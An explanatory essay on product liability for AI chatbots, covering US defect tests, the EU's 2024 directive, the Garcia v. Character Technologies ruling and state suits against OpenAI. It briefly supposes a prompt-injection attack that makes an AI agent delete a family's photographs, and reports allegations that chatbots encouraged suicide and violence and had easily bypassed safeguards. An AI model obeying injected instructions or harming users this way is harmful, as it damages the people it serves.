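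Courts mainly use two tests to judge whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the Restatement's test, the claimant has to point to a reasonable alternative design, and the court weighs its costs and benefits. States disagree about which test to use. California has accepted either one since 1978, although it does not always require the claimant to supply an alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court chose consumer expectations in a 2015 asbestos case and refused to make claimants prove that a better design existed.

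Both tests are awkward to apply to chatbots. Most users have heard that chatbots make things up, so a company could argue that they expect mistakes. By that reasoning, a product would become less defective as its reputation got worse. The best reply is that expectations depend on the kind of mistake. Someone who expects a wrong date in a history answer doesn't expect advice to stop taking insulin.

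A safer alternative design nearly always exists, because a developer can make a model refuse more questions. A court would therefore have to consider what other users lose, such as when a classifier blocks 20,000 harmless requests to catch 99 dangerous ones.

### A bad bottle or a bad design

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a million times, purely by chance, and one of these answers injures a user. The company must pay if the answer is like Escola's bottle. But if the chance of such an answer is part of the design, the company must pay only when the design fails the test.

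The argument for treating the harmful answer like an exploding bottle is that it fits the definition of a manufacturing defect. The company intended its chatbot to give harmless answers, and this one departed from that intention while the other 999,999 did not. A bottler with excellent inspectors would still have to pay if one bottle in a million exploded. Traynor's reasons also apply, since the user could not have spotted the flaw in advance and the company can spread the cost over many customers.

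The argument for calling a bad output a design defect is that every copy of the model is the same, whereas a cracked bottle differs from the bottles next to it. Every user ran the same risk, and the company produced that risk through its choice of training, temperature and filters. On this view, a manufacturing defect would be something like a damaged file on one server that made its copy of the model behave differently from the rest.

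Vaccine law supports treating a rare harm as a matter of design. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court considered an oral polio vaccine that gave polio to roughly one adult in a million. The dose that paralysed Davis was the vaccine the company had meant to make, so the court did not treat it as a manufacturing defect. It held that the company had a duty to warn people about the risk so that they could choose whether to take the vaccine.

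The bottle rule would also produce an odd result for the two systems with the same average risk, one that always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and one that fails at random. The first system's faults are fixed and identical in every copy, so they look like design defects. If courts treated the second system's failures as bad bottles, a company could get a more lenient rule by turning sampling off, even if its users were no safer.

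The disagreement is about what counts as the product. If each answer is a product, a harmful one has a manufacturing defect, but if the app is the product, its failure rate is part of the design. American courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, so it is hard to argue that each answer is a product. The design view therefore fits both the technology and the law better, but it can leave injured people without compensation.

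Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a year, and one in a million causes an injury that costs the victim $100,000. That is 1,000 injuries a year, costing victims $100 million in total. Extra safety training would cost $30 million a year and prevent 600 of these injuries, but nobody knows how to prevent the other 400. The table assumes that victims can prove their cases.

| | Bottle rule | Design rule |
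|---|---|---|
| Company skips the training | Pays victims $100 million | Pays victims $100 million |
| Company does the training | Pays $30 million for training and $40 million to victims | Pays $30 million for training, and victims bear $40 million |

Both rules give the company a reason to do the training. They differ over the 400 injuries that remain, which are residual risk in Guide 51's sense. A legislature that wants companies to pay for those injuries can require it directly, without treating each answer as a separate product. Congress did something similar for childhood vaccines in 1986 when it set up a compensation programme, now funded by a tax on each dose.

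### What a victim would have to prove

Under the bottle rule, a victim would need the saved conversation and evidence that the answer caused the injury. The victim would not have to reproduce the answer, just as Escola did not have to make a second bottle explode. A failed attempt to reproduce it would prove little under either rule. If the company's expert sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a system that fails once in a million times, there would be a 99.9 percent chance that every answer was harmless.

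Under the design rule, the victim would usually also need to show how often such answers occur and how much an alternative design would help. Experts could run the model millions of times, or calculate the probability directly, as Jones and colleagues do. Either way, they would need the version of the model that gave the answer, and the company may have retired that version.

Causation is harder still. Courts normally ask whether the injury would have happened under the alternative design. For a random system the answer is almost always no, but only because even the original design would almost certainly have given a harmless answer on a second try. Comparing failure rates makes more sense. If the original design fails at rate r₀ and the alternative at rate r₁, the share of injuries that the alternative would have prevented is:

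(r₀ − r₁) / r₀

In the example, r₀ is 1 in a million and r₁ is 0.4 in a million, so the share is 60 percent. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. All 1,000 victims could meet that standard, including the 400 whom the training would not have saved. If the training would have prevented only 400 injuries, each victim could show just a 40 percent chance that it would have saved them, and all 1,000 might lose. Yet the company would have saved $30 million by skipping training that would have prevented $40 million of harm.

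American courts have faced this problem in cases about toxic chemicals, and some require evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk, which is the same 50 percent threshold. Victims can prove their case more easily when the alternative design is a filter on the chatbot's answers, because an expert can run the saved answer through the filter and see whether it gets blocked.

### Europe's new directive

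The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and does not use the three American categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges ask what the public at large may expect, given how the company presents the product and how people will foreseeably use or misuse it. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

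A European judge therefore doesn't have to classify a harmful answer as a manufacturing defect or a design defect. But the judge must decide whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot will never give such an answer, or only that it will do so very rarely, and the directive sets no numerical limit.

Under the directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. When deciding whether a product is defective, judges must consider any ability it has to learn after sale. The preamble says that a company which designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. A company has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence in some cases. A developer that knows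 its model sometimes gives dangerous advice would struggle to use this defence merely because nobody could predict which user would get the advice.

The European Union also made defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court then presumes a defect in any of these situations, unless the company proves otherwise:

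- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include a rule in the EU AI Act.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, the claimant has to show only that it is likely, and need not explain how the AI system works. These rules should help a victim who has one saved conversation and no access to the model.

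An attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability if the product was defective. Suppose a criminal uses prompt injection to make an AI agent delete a family's photographs. The family could claim against the developer if the agent was less secure than the public is entitled to expect. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so the family could not use it to recover money lost through bad tax advice.

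The hardest question for chatbots is whether a harmful answer counts as a fault in the software or as information, which the preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is also just wrong advice. The claimant could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dose by running. The reply seems stronger, since the directive covers damage that software causes "through its execution", but no court has had the chance to apply the new text.

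EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 law still governs older products, but an old product counts as new if a software update or continuous learning substantially changes it. A chatbot released in 2025 may therefore not stay under the old law for long. A directive generally doesn't let one private party sue another directly, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for its parliament to act.

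### The *Garcia* ruling

The best-known chatbot case in the United States began with the more basic question of whether the chatbot was a product at all. In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that he had become addicted to the app and that its design had caused his death.

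The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech that users had a right to receive. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a large body of precedent supporting the First Amendment argument, including cases in which courts dismissed claims that books, films or games had led a young person to suicide or murder.

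In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or any way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

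This distinction works for a missing age check but is much less clear for a harmful sentence from a model. A developer's choices about training and filters largely determine what a model outputs, so a plaintiff can usually turn a complaint about the words into a complaint about the design. If courts always allow this, the exception for ideas will mean little, but if they never do, a victim of one random harmful answer may have no claim, even when the company could easily have prevented it.

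On free speech, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stressed "at this stage" and thought the judge was uncomfortable with such a new question. FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, calls the analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

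The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that point. It did not decide whether the app was defective, which test for a defective design applied, or whether the app caused Sewell's death. It also let a failure-to-warn claim go ahead, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

No jury answered these questions because Character.AI settled, as *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in June. By then courts had also rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Losing that defence doesn't make a company liable, but it gives the claimant a chance to prove a defect.

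### Selling a chatbot as "safe"

State governments have mostly sued under consumer-protection laws instead. These laws forbid companies to mislead buyers, and a state can win under them without proving that a product was defective. Kentucky brought the first state case over an AI chatbot, against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its suit combined product-liability and consumer-protection claims, and the Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe".

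Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that some of its safeguards are easy to bypass. They also argue that OpenAI's age rating for the app and its pledge to devote more computing power to safety research helped create a false impression of safety. The states still have to prove these allegations.

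Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want the courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "no system can be perfect" and reports that it promised to keep working with experts on more safeguards. OpenAI also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

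OpenAI is right that no system can be perfect, and this is a good answer to the claim that a single harmful conversation proves a defect. It is a weaker answer to a charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI led people to believe. The averages are also limited evidence, because the average can be low even if a small number of teenagers use the product for hours and face most of the risk.

Much will depend on the exact words OpenAI used. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* gives two examples from Florida's complaint. On its website, OpenAI defined safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This definition is relative because mitigating a harm does not mean eliminating it. In advertising aimed at parents, the company promised "always-on teen safety protections". A parent could take this to mean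 that the protections always work, but OpenAI could reply that it promised only to keep them always switched on.

American courts often excuse vague boasts, such as "the best coffee in town", because no reasonable buyer relies on them. A company might defend the bare word "safe" on the same grounds, but the defence is much weaker when the company is reassuring parents about a product their children use. ISO/IEC advises against using the word, and a company that uses it anyway could lose money in a consumer-protection case.

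Calling a product safe can also affect a claim that it is defective. If a court asks what consumers expect, an advertisement that promises safety is evidence that they expected a high level of safety. European judges must consider a product's presentation for a similar reason. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers may therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that sells the same chatbot as an experimental tool for adults.

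Texas has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In November, California accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, as Scripps News reports in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems.

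If a court reads "safe" as a promise of no risk, one dangerous answer makes the claim false, and OpenAI's statement that no system can be perfect would help the states. If the court reads "safe" as a promise of acceptable risk, the states will need evidence of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers, how serious the results are, and what OpenAI knew about both when it made its claims.
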